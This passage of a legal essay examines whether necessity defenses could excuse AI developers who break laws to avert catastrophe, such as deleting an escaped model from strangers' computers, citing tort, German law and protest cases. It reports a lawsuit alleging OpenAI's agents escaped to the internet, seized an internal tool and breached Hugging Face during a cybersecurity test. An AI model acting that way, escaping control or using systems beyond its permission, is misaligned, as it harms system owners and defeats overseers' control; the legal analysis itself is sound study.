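A private company can try to invoke the right because it belongs to individuals. Section 196 of the *Restatement* allows anyone to enter land if he reasonably believes it necessary to avert "an imminent public disaster", and section 262 applies the same rule to goods. *Necessity*, a set of course notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, describes this as a complete defense to a trespass suit, provided the person also acted reasonably. Cohan reports that courts have not decided how many people must be in danger before a necessity counts as public.

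According to the *Restatement*'s comments, it is ordinarily unreasonable for a private person to act on his own initiative once the authorities have taken control. He may act if no competent official is available, or if the official unreasonably refuses to act. Cohan describes a case in which a grain terminal's employees cast off a burning ship against the fire chief's orders. Firefighters had almost put the fire out, but the move delayed them by hours, and an explosion killed one person. The court found that the danger to the terminal was not imminent enough to justify this, and made the terminal pay punitive damages as well as the loss.

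Public necessity can seem unfair to the owner. A dock owner gets paid when somebody damages his dock to save a ship, but he may get nothing when somebody destroys it to save a city, even though a whole city could easily share the cost. The *Restatement* calls the moral obligation to compensate such owners "obviously very great" and attributes the lack of a legal remedy to rules that protect governments from being sued. Some legislatures have provided for compensation. A New York ordinance of 1806 directed the mayor to compensate people whose property was destroyed on his orders to stop a fire, and Murray hoped that California's legislature would address the problem too.

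The rule has two main justifications. Rescuers who had to pay for the damage they caused might decide not to save other people, and a house that is about to burn down is worth very little. The second justification does not apply to property that would otherwise have survived. Cohan finds that the owners who win compensation are usually those whose property was neither part of the danger nor likely to be destroyed.

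### German law

The German Civil Code comes closer to *Vincent*. Under section 904, translated in LawEuro's *Book 3. Law of Property*, an owner may not stop someone from interfering with his property if the interference is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is disproportionately greater than the harm to the owner. The owner can then claim compensation, and the section does not make this depend on how many people the interference saves.

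Section 228 covers property that is itself the source of the danger, such as a vicious dog. LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* requires that the damage be necessary and not "out of proportion to the danger". This test is easier to meet than section 904's, because the harm averted need not be much greater than the harm done. A person who acts under section 228 owes compensation only if he was to blame for the danger.

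The Minnesota majority in *Vincent* hinted at a similar distinction when it noted that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had threatened anyone. In the rival-run case, if the competitor's run was dangerous, the developer could argue that it owes nothing because it destroyed the source of the danger. An American court would probably also consider whether the competitor had been careless.

Section 904 does not specify who must pay when one person damages property to save another person. *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden* (de la Durantaye, 2014) reports that German courts and scholars have argued for a century over whether the person who acted or the person he saved should pay. American law is inconsistent on the same point. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* holds the person who acted liable, while a later *Restatement* on restitution and unjust enrichment holds someone else liable.

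### Why a justified actor should pay

If the crew of the *Reynolds* did nothing wrong, it is not obvious why the ship's owner should have owed anything. De la Durantaye finds that most American scholars think the court decided *Vincent* correctly but disagree considerably about why.

One explanation is unjust enrichment, the principle that people should give up benefits they have unfairly gained at others' expense. The ship's owner saved a valuable ship by letting it damage the dock. But the court awarded the cost of the damage, not a share of what the owner had saved. If the ship had sunk anyway, its owner would have gained nothing, yet the dock's owners would have had just as good a claim to the $500.

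A second explanation relies on corrective justice, the idea that a person who wrongs someone has a duty to repair the resulting loss. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known example in a 1978 essay on euthanasia. His backpacker acts much like the hiker, but burns the cabin owner's furniture. Feinberg thought the backpacker was clearly justified but still owed the owner compensation. On this view, a stronger reason can override a right without canceling it. Jules Coleman developed the idea in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) by distinguishing violating a right, which is unjustified, from infringing one, which may be justified. He argues that both can create a duty to repair the loss.

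This explains the hiker's debt without treating the break-in as wrong. However, the owner had no right to keep the hiker out during the storm, so it is unclear which right the hiker infringed. Coleman's supporters could answer that ownership includes several rights, and the storm suspended the owner's right to exclude people but not his right to the value of his furniture. This answer describes the law accurately but nearly restates the rule it is meant to explain.

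Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein defend a third account, based on Immanuel Kant's legal philosophy. They hold that private law protects each person's freedom from being subject to other people's purposes, and that one person's need, however great, does not give him ownership of another's things. On this view, the crew used the dock for the shipowner's purposes, so the shipowner had to pay for the damage. The account has more trouble explaining why Putnam could not untie the boat in *Ploof* if need creates no claim on other people's property. Kant denied any right of necessity. He thought that a shipwrecked man who pushed another off a plank to save himself did wrong, even though no threat of punishment could have deterred him.

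The theories also differ over public necessity. Coleman's account and the Kantian one both suggest that Surocco deserved some compensation, though perhaps only the value of a house that was about to burn. Under unjust enrichment, the neighbors whose houses survived would have to pay. Geary's lawyers likewise argued that if anyone had to pay, the people who benefited should contribute. If a developer prevented a worldwide catastrophe, everyone alive would have benefited, and the most practical way to collect their shares would be through taxes. That would be a good reason for governments to set up a compensation fund, but it would not excuse the developer from paying if it had created the danger.

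### The escaped model in a civil court

Suppose the copy in the escaped-model case has spread to 10,000 strangers' computers, and the developer deletes it from all of them. The owners spend an average of $200 each checking their machines afterward. The deletion also crashes 100 of the machines, with an average loss of $30,000 each. In total the owners lose $5 million, $2 million from the checks and $3 million from the crashes.

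The owners could sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's goods. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that an electronic intrusion qualifies as this tort only if it damages the computer or impairs its operation, so the claim would mostly help the owners of the 100 machines that crashed. The state's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader because it lets owners sue for damage or loss, including reasonable spending to check whether an intruder changed anything. A suit under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually requires at least $5,000 of losses in a year, which few of the owners could show individually.

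Courts would then have to decide whether a privilege developed in cases about docks and houses applies to computers. It probably does for trespass claims, because a computer is personal property, and Munson wrote that necessity excuses interference with personal property as well as entry on land. It would be strange for courts to extend the tort to electronic intrusions without also extending the defense. Munson also cited an early case that closely resembles this situation, in which a man's captured cattle escaped onto another person's land and the court allowed him to enter and retake them.

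The statutes are harder to resolve because they do not mention necessity. The developer could argue that legislatures write such laws expecting the usual common-law defenses to apply. The owners could answer that the statutes list their own exceptions and that judges should not add to them. If the owners are right, they could avoid the privilege by suing under the statute, and the developer would have to pay regardless of its reasons.

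The developer might cite by analogy section 867 of the German Civil Code, which covers retrieving lost property. If a thing ends up on someone else's land, the landowner must let its possessor find and remove it, and can claim compensation for any resulting damage. If he expects damage, he can also demand security in advance, unless delay would be dangerous. The section would not apply directly because a software copy is not a physical thing. It also requires the landowner to give permission and does not authorize the possessor to enter secretly.

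If the privilege applies to computers, the developer would prefer public necessity, because then it might not have to pay the $5 million. For that defense, it would have to show that it reasonably believed a public disaster was imminent, and that officials could not deal with it or had unreasonably refused to. Private necessity requires only a threat of serious harm, and the copy's unauthorized use of the computers might be enough. The developer could therefore justify the deletion more easily as private necessity, but would have to pay for the damage.

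The developer might also claim to have entered each computer for the owner's benefit. Under section 197, a person who enters land for the owner's benefit does not owe compensation, but he loses the privilege if he knows the owner would refuse. A bank or a hospital, for example, would probably want its own staff to remove the copy. The developer could hardly claim to be helping such owners if it kept the deletion secret because it expected them to refuse.

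The duty not to resist also works poorly for computers. Putnam was liable for casting off the boat, but his caretaker could see the storm. A company's security staff would see only an unknown intruder deleting files, so it would be unreasonable to make them liable for blocking it. Courts could solve this by imposing the duty only after the developer had identified itself and explained the danger, which would also give the developer a legal reason to contact owners first.

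The owners may have a better claim over the escape than over the deletion. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that tests a powerful model by having it write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's security and spreads to millions of machines. They think the company could be liable for negligence. They also discuss strict liability, which applies even to careful people who do abnormally dangerous things such as storing explosives in a city, but note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a developer's model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, courts let a jury decide whether the developer was negligent, even without further evidence of carelessness.

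A negligent developer could have to pay for the deletion even if public necessity justified it. In *Mouse's Case* (1608), which Munson discusses, a ferry carrying 47 passengers ran into a storm, and a passenger threw another man's casket overboard to save everyone. The court held that the passenger had acted lawfully and that the owner had to bear the loss if only the storm was to blame. But if the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the owner could sue him. A developer that carelessly let its model escape and then carried out the deletion would be in the position of both the passenger and the ferryman. Prior fault can defeat the necessity defense in criminal law, but a court in a tort case could accept that the deletion was lawful and still make the developer pay for it because of its earlier carelessness.

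| Court's finding | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private necessity | Pays the $5 million | Pays the $5 million and for harm the copy did |
| Public necessity | Owners bear the $5 million | Probably pays the $5 million and for harm the copy did |
| No privilege | Pays the $5 million, perhaps with punitive damages | Pays for both, perhaps with punitive damages |

The table assumes that strict liability does not apply. If it did, even a careful developer might have to pay for what the copy did before the deletion. The theories of compensation support making the developer pay in most of these situations, because it used the owners' computers to solve its own problem and limited its own future liability by stopping the copy. Lewis's argument that the dock's owners had accepted the risk would not help the developer, because most of the computers' owners never had a contract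 with it.

### The suit over the Hugging Face breach

A lawsuit has raised the question of who is responsible when an AI system breaks into someone's computers. In a complaint dated September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges about 700 agents took part and gained administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

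LASST argues that OpenAI broke section 502, which covers people who "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone else's computer to be accessed. OpenAI might answer that its agents did the hacking. To block that defense, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026. In a suit over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, the section bars a defendant that developed, modified or used the system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

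The section rules out one defense, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The complaint's timeline seems more useful for that. It alleges that the agents had found a way onto the internet by May 26 and took over an internal software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. If this is accurate, OpenAI had reason to expect more trouble, though that may be better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge. British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests it is unclear when negligently releasing a harmful AI system is an offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

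OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and may also have trouble showing that the breach injured it. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident, time they could have spent on other projects.

The suit does not raise necessity, because the agents were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test and nobody claims that breaking into Hugging Face prevented any harm. If a developer later entered others' computers to delete an escaped model, section 1714.46 would stop the developer from blaming the model for the escape, but would not obviously prevent a necessity defense for the deletion.

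The outcome could still affect such a developer. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access any computer without authorization, directly or through its agents. Read literally, the order would prohibit OpenAI from deleting an escaped copy on a stranger's machine, even in an emergency. A judge who granted the order could avoid this by adding an exception or by letting OpenAI ask for permission on short notice.

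LASST is not asking for damages. Hugging Face had separately demanded $100 million from OpenAI, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Hugging Face had not sued and that nothing was forcing OpenAI to pay. LASST's founder said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action. A right to compensation is worth little if the owner doesn't enforce it, and most people who lost a few hundred dollars would not hire a lawyer.

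### Acting first and paying later

A developer might read *Vincent* as permission to do whatever it believes necessary, as long as it pays for the damage. This reading has some appeal, because a developer that has to pay for its victims' losses has a reason to choose the least destructive method. Its willingness to pay may also be evidence of good faith. In the escaped-model case, a developer that announced what it had done and compensated every owner would have treated them about as well as it could after the fact.

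But paying does not create the privilege. The ship's owner could use the dock because there was a storm, and it owed the $500 as a result of that use. If the developer mistakenly and unreasonably believed that its act was necessary, it is an ordinary trespasser and may owe punitive damages. If paying were enough, a rich company could buy the right to sabotage its competitors. Even if disabling a rival's training run cost the rival a billion dollars, a leading developer might gain more than that from the delay.

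A developer also cannot pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company no financial reason to avoid damage beyond that amount. Suppose that a developer worth $100 billion carries out a worldwide halt and causes $1 trillion in losses. Even if the courts took everything it had, the victims would recover only a tenth of their losses. Its shareholders would normally not have to make up the difference, and its insurers would probably refuse to cover deliberate damage.

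Compensation is least adequate when someone dies. The property privileges in the *Restatement* concern land and goods, and nothing in *Vincent* suggests that the crew could have killed a dockworker to save the ship and then paid his widow. Courts can award money to a victim's family, but much of it is usually for lost income and companionship, so the developer would owe very little for the deaths of elderly patients with no close relatives.

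Liability would also do little to restrain a developer that sincerely expected human extinction, since it would consider bankruptcy the better outcome. Liability would have more effect on careful developers that feared lesser harms, though not always a good effect. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability can discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing their systems' risks. A developer that had to pay for every computer it cleaned might stop looking for copies too soon.

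Legislatures could reduce this problem by requiring developers to buy insurance or set money aside before they train dangerous models. The requirement could follow the German rule on retrieving property from someone else's land, which lets the landowner ask for security before the damage happens. A $5 million fund would cover the deletion on 10,000 computers, but no company could set aside enough to cover a worldwide halt.

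## How courts have treated claims of preventing catastrophe

No court appears to have tried an AI developer for a crime it committed to prevent a catastrophe. The closest precedents are trials of protesters who occupied or damaged property because they feared nuclear war, climate change or, most recently, AI. Courts let a few of them present a necessity defense. Two judges in Europe accepted the defense and acquitted climate protesters, but higher courts overturned both acquittals.

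### Nuclear weapons

In September 1980, eight peace activists, including the brothers Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. They smashed missile components with hammers and poured human blood on the premises, causing about $28,000 in damage. They admitted this and argued that they had acted to prevent a nuclear holocaust. The trial judge let them explain their reasons to the jury, but he excluded their expert witnesses and told the jurors that the law did not allow that defense. In March 1981 the jury convicted them of burglary, criminal mischief and conspiracy.

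In *Com. v. Berrigan* (1984), a Pennsylvania intermediate appeals court ordered a new trial. The court applied the state's version of the Model Penal Code's necessity section and asked whether the activists had honestly and reasonably believed that their conduct was necessary.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed that decision and reinstated the sentences in *Com. v. Berrigan* (1985). It relied on a different section of the state's code, which justifies damaging property if the same act would be privileged in a civil suit. The court therefore adopted the rules on public necessity from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* and set out four requirements. The defendant must have faced a public disaster that was "clear and imminent, not debatable or speculative", the same words the Massachusetts court used in *Leno*. He must also have reasonably expected his act to be effective, and there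 must have been no effective legal alternative and no legislative purpose to exclude the defense. If the evidence falls short on any of these, the judge may refuse the defense and exclude evidence on the other three.

The activists' defense failed because they could not show that the harm was imminent or that their actions would prevent it. The plant made only the casings, and the court called the link between making casings and using warheads "pure conjecture and speculation". It also held that nobody could reasonably expect to prevent a nuclear war by breaking some casings. The courts' conclusions depended largely on how they defined the harm. The intermediate court had treated it as the use of nuclear weapons, while the Supreme Court considered only the manufacturing that the activists had interrupted.

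Prosecutors could cite *Berrigan* in the rival-run case, because training a model is also manufacturing. The developer could answer that a warhead does nothing until somebody decides to use it, whereas an uncontrollable AI system might act without anyone's decision. If the developer could prove this about the competitor's model, fewer steps would separate manufacture from catastrophe than in *Berrigan*, but the developer would still have to show that the model was likely to get past the competitor's safeguards.

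The court also approved the exclusion of the experts. It said jurors don't need an expert to tell them that nuclear weapons kill masses of people, just as they don't need one to explain how people "dial a telephone, chew gum, or tie their shoes". This is a weak reason for excluding all the activists' evidence, because some of it concerned the likelihood of nuclear war, which jurors do not know from everyday life. A developer would have a better claim to call experts, because few jurors know how an AI model might escape control. But the more expert testimony a developer needs to establish the danger, the easier it is for prosecutors to call the danger debatable.

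English judges considered a longer causal chain in *Hill and Hall* (1989), as described in the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law No 1 of 2023* (2024). Two people had hacksaw blades and meant to cut the fence of an American naval facility in Wales. They hoped the Americans would decide that the base was insecure and close it, removing the Soviet Union's reason to attack the area where the defendants lived. They relied on a statutory defense for people who damage property to protect other property. The judges accepted that their belief was genuine but held that cutting the fence was too remote from protecting their homes.

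### Climate protests in North America

In October 2016, when the climate activist Kenneth Ward closed an oil pipeline valve in Washington State, other activists tried to do the same in Minnesota. The Climate Litigation Database's entry on *State v. Klapstein* covers their case at three levels of court. Two of the activists used bolt cutters to enter a valve station and cut a chain on a valve, a third filmed them, and a fourth warned the pipeline's operator. The charges included felony damage to property.

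The trial judge ruled in 2017 that all four defendants could present a necessity defense. Under Minnesota's demanding test, the harm from obeying the law must significantly exceed the harm from breaking it, the defendant must be in danger of imminent physical harm, there must be no legal alternative, and breaking the law must directly prevent the harm. The judge expected the evidence to be "focused, direct, and presented in a non-cumulative manner" and later limited the defense to five expert witnesses, who had to testify in person.

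Prosecutors appealed the ruling before the trial, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected the appeal, but only because they could not yet show that the ruling would have a critical impact on their case. The court did not decide whether climate change could support the defense. One judge dissented, writing that the activists could not prove a lack of legal alternatives, an imminent harm or a direct causal link. The state's Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

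The trial of three of the activists began in October 2018. On the second day, after the prosecution had presented its evidence, the judge dismissed the charges because there was too little evidence that the activists had damaged the pipeline, so they never called their experts. *Klapstein* is weak support for necessity as a defense to pipeline sabotage because no jury considered the defense and no appeals court approved it.

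A judge may allow expert testimony and still keep the necessity defense from the jury. In September 2014, five people blocked railroad tracks in Washington State to protest oil trains. The Stranger (2016) reported that Judge Anthony Howard allowed three days of testimony from witnesses including a climate scientist, a doctor and a railroad whistleblower. He then refused to instruct the jury on necessity. The state's appeals courts were later more receptive to the defense in the cases of Ward and the railroad protester George Taylor.

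Howard Breen and Melanie Murray, charged over a series of disruptive protests on Vancouver Island, Canada, argued that climate change was an imminent peril "to all humanity". Judge Ronald Lamperson rejected their necessity defense at an early stage of the case, in May 2024, according to CTV News' *Judge rejects 'necessity defence' from B.C. climate activists charged in disruptive protests*.

### Two acquittals and their reversal

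The best-known acquittal came from Switzerland. In November 2018, twelve climate activists staged a tennis match inside a Lausanne branch of Credit Suisse to protest the bank's investments in fossil fuels and urge Roger Federer to end his sponsorship deal with it. They were fined a total of 21,600 Swiss francs for trespassing and challenged the fines. Judge Philippe Colelough acquitted them on January 13, 2020. According to a summary by Climate Change Laws of the World, he found that the imminent danger of the climate crisis made their actions necessary and proportionate.

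The cantonal appeals court reversed the acquittal that September. It accepted that climate change was an imminent danger, because heat waves, forest fires and floods were already harming people. But, according to the University of Zurich's *Lausanne Action Climat* (2023), the court found that the activists had not met the requirement of "absolute subsidiarity", which permits lawbreaking only as a last resort.

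The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the convictions on May 26, 2021, for different reasons. It held that a danger is immediate only if it will materialize within hours of the crime at the latest (Thommen 2024, *Lausanne Action Climat*). It also held that the Swiss necessity provision protects only the interests of individuals, not collective interests. The court refused to accept a mistaken belief in an emergency as a reason to acquit the activists. They took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, where it was still pending in May 2023 (Bluwstein, Demay and Benoit 2023).

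The second part of the Swiss rule seems odd for dangers that kill people, since a heat wave's victims are individuals even if nobody can name them in advance. It makes more sense as a way of leaving general policy to politicians. In the escaped-model case, a developer could satisfy this part by relying on the interests of the particular people whose computers the copy was using. The developer might also meet the time limit if the copy was about to damage those computers. In the rival-run and worldwide-halt cases, a danger expected months later would fail the time limit even if everyone agreed it was real.

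The other acquittal came from Flensburg, in northern Germany, where an activist had occupied a tree to stop a landowner from clearing a small wood near the railroad station. In November 2022 a local judge acquitted him of trespass under section 34 of the German Criminal Code, giving great weight to the constitution's protection of the climate. The Higher Regional Court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal in August 2023.

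The Flensburg protest resembles a developer's sabotage more than the tennis match does, because the man protected the tree directly. Nobody could safely cut it down while he was in it, so he did not need to persuade anyone to save it. But he would have had to save a vast number of trees to noticeably affect the climate. Similarly, a developer that disabled one training run would do little to reduce a danger that came from the whole industry, unless that run was unusually dangerous.

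### The English consent defense

English protesters have had more success with a defense that does not require an emergency. Under section 5(2)(a) of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person who damages property has a lawful excuse if he honestly believes that the owner would have consented had the owner known of the damage "and its circumstances". The belief need not be reasonable. The Attorney General's Office said environmental campaigners had won acquittals with this argument in the year before the office asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law.

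The test case concerned a climate group called Beyond Politics, later Burning Pink. In July and August 2020, its members threw pink paint at the offices of four charities and four political parties, and one of them broke a window at the Labour Party's headquarters. The repairs cost about £36,500 in total. The defendants pleaded necessity along with several other defenses. Before the trial, the judge ruled that no evidence supported necessity, but he allowed the consent defense.

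One defendant, whom the court called C, testified that the occupiers would have agreed to "a bit of pink paint being thrown" if they had been emotionally engaged with the climate crisis. The jury acquitted her and acquitted each co-defendant of at least one charge.

In March 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the "circumstances" of damage include its time, place and extent, and the fact that it was part of a climate change protest, but not the importance or urgency of the cause. Evidence about the effects of climate change is therefore inadmissible on this defense. C's acquittal stood, because the statute that lets the government refer a point of law after an acquittal does not allow the court to change the verdict.

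The judges contrasted the paint with a stranger who breaks a car window to free a child on a hot day. The stranger can expect the owner's consent because the child's danger is directly connected to the broken window. The escaped-model case is similar, since a developer might honestly believe that the computers' owners would want the copy gone. But English law usually deals with deleting data under the Computer Misuse Act, so the defense would mainly matter if the deletion damaged the machines themselves. The defense would not help in the rival-run case, because no developer could sincerely believe that a competitor would agree to have its own training run sabotaged.

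The decision also allows judges to withdraw a defense based on an honest but implausible claim if no reasonable jury could accept it, although they should use "considerable caution". The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier opinion by Lord Hoffmann, who complained that protesters were using trials as "the continuation of protest by other means" and wrote that evidence supporting their opinions about the legality of the acts in question was inadmissible. That complaint applies less easily to a developer that acted in secret and did not want to publicize its views in court.

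### The blockade of OpenAI

The first trial of this kind over AI arose from a protest by Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing artificial superintelligence. On February 22, 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, the police cited them and cut the chain.

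One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. At the start of her trial, she said that her attorney, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. She had cited a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us". The defense wanted Altman to testify, and somebody had served him with a subpoena on stage at a public event (Levy, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025). The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defense, and guessed that the trial would then take about ten days.

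In June 2026 a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She faced up to a year in jail. The court sentenced her to 14 days, and she reported to jail in August. Credit for time served reduced the sentence to about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

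No published account appears to establish whether the judge instructed the jury on necessity. The San Francisco District Attorney's announcement of the verdict, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, does not mention the defense. In it, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins says the jury rejected the idea that protesters may endanger the public "as a means to an end". ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. Both statements could mean that jurors considered necessity and rejected it, or that the judge never let them consider it. The conviction is therefore poor evidence of how a jury would respond to a properly presented claim about AI risk.

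Kaufmyn would have had trouble with several parts of California's test even if the judge allowed the defense. She could have continued her protest lawfully on the sidewalk. Chaining a door for part of a Saturday would not stop OpenAI from training models, so the blockade could prevent a catastrophe only by persuading other people to act. In an interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said that AI might eventually kill everyone, but she also objected to surveillance, job losses and the use of AI in war. These may all be good reasons to protest, but a court would find it hard to treat them as a single emergency.

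In another California case, Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, entered poultry farms with other activists and took animals they believed were suffering, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The California Court of Appeal refused him the necessity defense. But Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains that the court held he should have been allowed to argue that he sincerely believed necessity made his conduct lawful. Such a mistake about the law can defeat a charge that requires a specific intent, such as conspiracy or trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. Hsiung had evidence of good faith because a law professor and a former prosecutor had told him that his plan was legal.

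One of Kaufmyn's convictions was for that kind of trespass, though it is not clear whether she tried this argument. A company could easily pay for similar legal opinions before it acted, but it would need lawyers who could honestly advise that sabotage was lawful, and most of the decisions they would find go against that conclusion.

### Testimony about extinction

The clearest ruling on evidence of AI catastrophe comes from a civil case that did not involve the necessity defense. Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and OpenAI in federal court in Oakland, California, alleging that they had looted the charity he helped found by turning it into a commercial venture. His lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is one of the best-known experts on AI risk.

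On April 30, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could not tell the jury about extinction or catastrophe. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called these "real risks" and said many experts agreed. The judge replied, "I believe you may believe that." She said Russell could testify about the risks she had found credible. She found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the dangers he described. Musk lost in May because he had sued too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers made clear early in the trial that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers.

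Her main reason was relevance. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had violated a charitable trust, which they could have done even if AI was harmless. But in a necessity case the defendant has to prove the danger, so a judge could not exclude the same testimony as a distraction. Gonzalez Rogers said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity. The lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in November might come closer to that, although it is in a state court. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit cites catastrophic risks.

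Her remark about credible risks is more worrying for a developer. Federal judges must check that expert testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. An estimate of the chance of human extinction has no record of past extinctions to support it, so a skeptical judge could exclude it even in a necessity trial. A judge would be much less likely to exclude testimony about what a model did on a particular day, because engineers could check it against the logs.

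### Why the claims fail

Judges have most often rejected these claims because the danger was not imminent. The table shows courts' main grounds for denying the necessity defense to people who said they were preventing large-scale harm. A blank cell means the requirement was not one of the court's main grounds.

| Decision | Danger not imminent | Act would not prevent it | Lawful alternatives remained |
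|---|---|---|---|
| *Warshow* (nuclear power, 1979) | Yes | | |
| *Berrigan* (nuclear weapons, 1985) | Yes | Yes | |
| *Schoon* (war in El Salvador, 1991) | | Yes | Yes |
| *Leno* (AIDS, 1993) | Yes | | |
| Lausanne appeals court (climate, 2020) | | | Yes |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court (climate, 2021) | Yes | | |

Courts found imminence lacking in four of the six decisions, and each of the other two requirements lacking in two. A court that finds one requirement missing can stop there, so the defendants in *Warshow* and *Leno* may not have met the others either. Imminence is often the easiest requirement to decide because a court needs little evidence to see that a disaster has no specific date.

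The size of the feared disaster made little difference. No judge in these cases found that $28,000 of damage was a greater harm than nuclear war. In *Schoon*, the court rejected the protesters' comparison of harms, but only because it refused to count a lawful government policy as a harm. A developer that spent most of its trial proving that extinction would be terrible would therefore be arguing a point courts have seldom disputed.

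Higher courts have usually overturned early defense victories on whether the act was justified. They reversed both European acquittals and the intermediate court's order for a new trial in *Berrigan*. Rulings that allowed a defendant to present evidence have done better on appeal. The ruling in *Klapstein* was upheld, and Washington's appeals courts sided with Ward and Taylor on the same question. An appeals court can allow such evidence without deciding that shutting down a pipeline is justified.

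This record is too small to yield a reliable success rate, and it is somewhat misleading. American prosecutors cannot appeal a jury's acquittal, and in England the government can obtain a ruling on the law but cannot undo the verdict. Jurors don't explain their decisions, so an acquittal on necessity sets no precedent and may attract little attention. German and Swiss prosecutors can appeal acquittals, which is why higher courts had the chance to reverse the acquittals in Flensburg and Lausanne. A sympathetic jury could permanently acquit a developer, but a judge would first have to let the jury consider the defense.

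### How a developer compares with a protester

A developer's strongest advantage over most protesters is that its crime could stop a training run without changing anyone's mind. That would answer the objection in *Hill and Hall* to the long chain of events between the crime and the harm it was meant to prevent. But the developer would still have to prove that the catastrophe was imminent, and most of the other claims failed for lack of imminence.

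A developer would also have better evidence. Kaufmyn needed Altman's testimony because the companies that build the most advanced models hold much of what is known about them. A developer could call its own researchers to describe what they had seen its models do. In the escaped-model case, they could show the jury exactly when the copy left the company's computers and where it went. That evidence comes much closer to showing the "clear" danger that *Berrigan* requires than a general prediction about AI does. The developer would know less about a competitor's model, and its expertise could also work against it. If it had told customers and regulators that its own similar systems were safe, prosecutors would ask why the competitor's model was so much more dangerous.

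A developer would do far more damage than these protesters did. The General Electric plant in *Berrigan* lost about $28,000, the London offices lost about £36,500, and the tennis players in Lausanne apparently damaged nothing. If disabling a rival's training run cost the rival a billion dollars, the loss would be more than 35,000 times that in *Berrigan*. Damage on that scale need not defeat the defense when billions of lives are at stake, but it would make a judge more reluctant to find the evidence good enough for a jury. The worldwide-halt case, in which people die, is even further from anything these courts considered.

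The developer's commercial interest would also weaken its defense. The judge in *Schoon* accepted that the protesters' motives were purely humanitarian, and nobody suggested that Kaufmyn had a commercial motive. A developer that disabled its main competitor could gain billions of dollars from the crime. Necessity does not formally require a pure motive, so this would not by itself defeat the defense. But jurors have to decide whether the developer sincerely and reasonably believed in the danger, and they may doubt a belief that is so profitable. Gonzalez Rogers's comment about Musk suggests that judges notice this too. The problem would be smaller in the escaped-model case, because the developer would gain little from deleting a copy of its own model beyond lower liability for damages.

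Finally, officials are more likely to listen to a developer than to a protester. Kaufmyn could lawfully protest on the sidewalk outside OpenAI, but that had almost no chance of stopping the company's research, so under *Bailey* she could at least argue that she had no real alternative. That argument would be much harder for a developer that can show officials its own data and get an answer the same day.

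## Private judgment, advance planning and answering for the act afterwards

Everyone who pleads necessity has already decided privately that breaking the law was justified. A hiker who breaks into a cabin during a storm has nobody to ask first, while an AI developer might make the decision in a boardroom after years of preparation, about a danger that governments also knew of. This difference could matter even if both met every other requirement of the defense.

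### Who may decide

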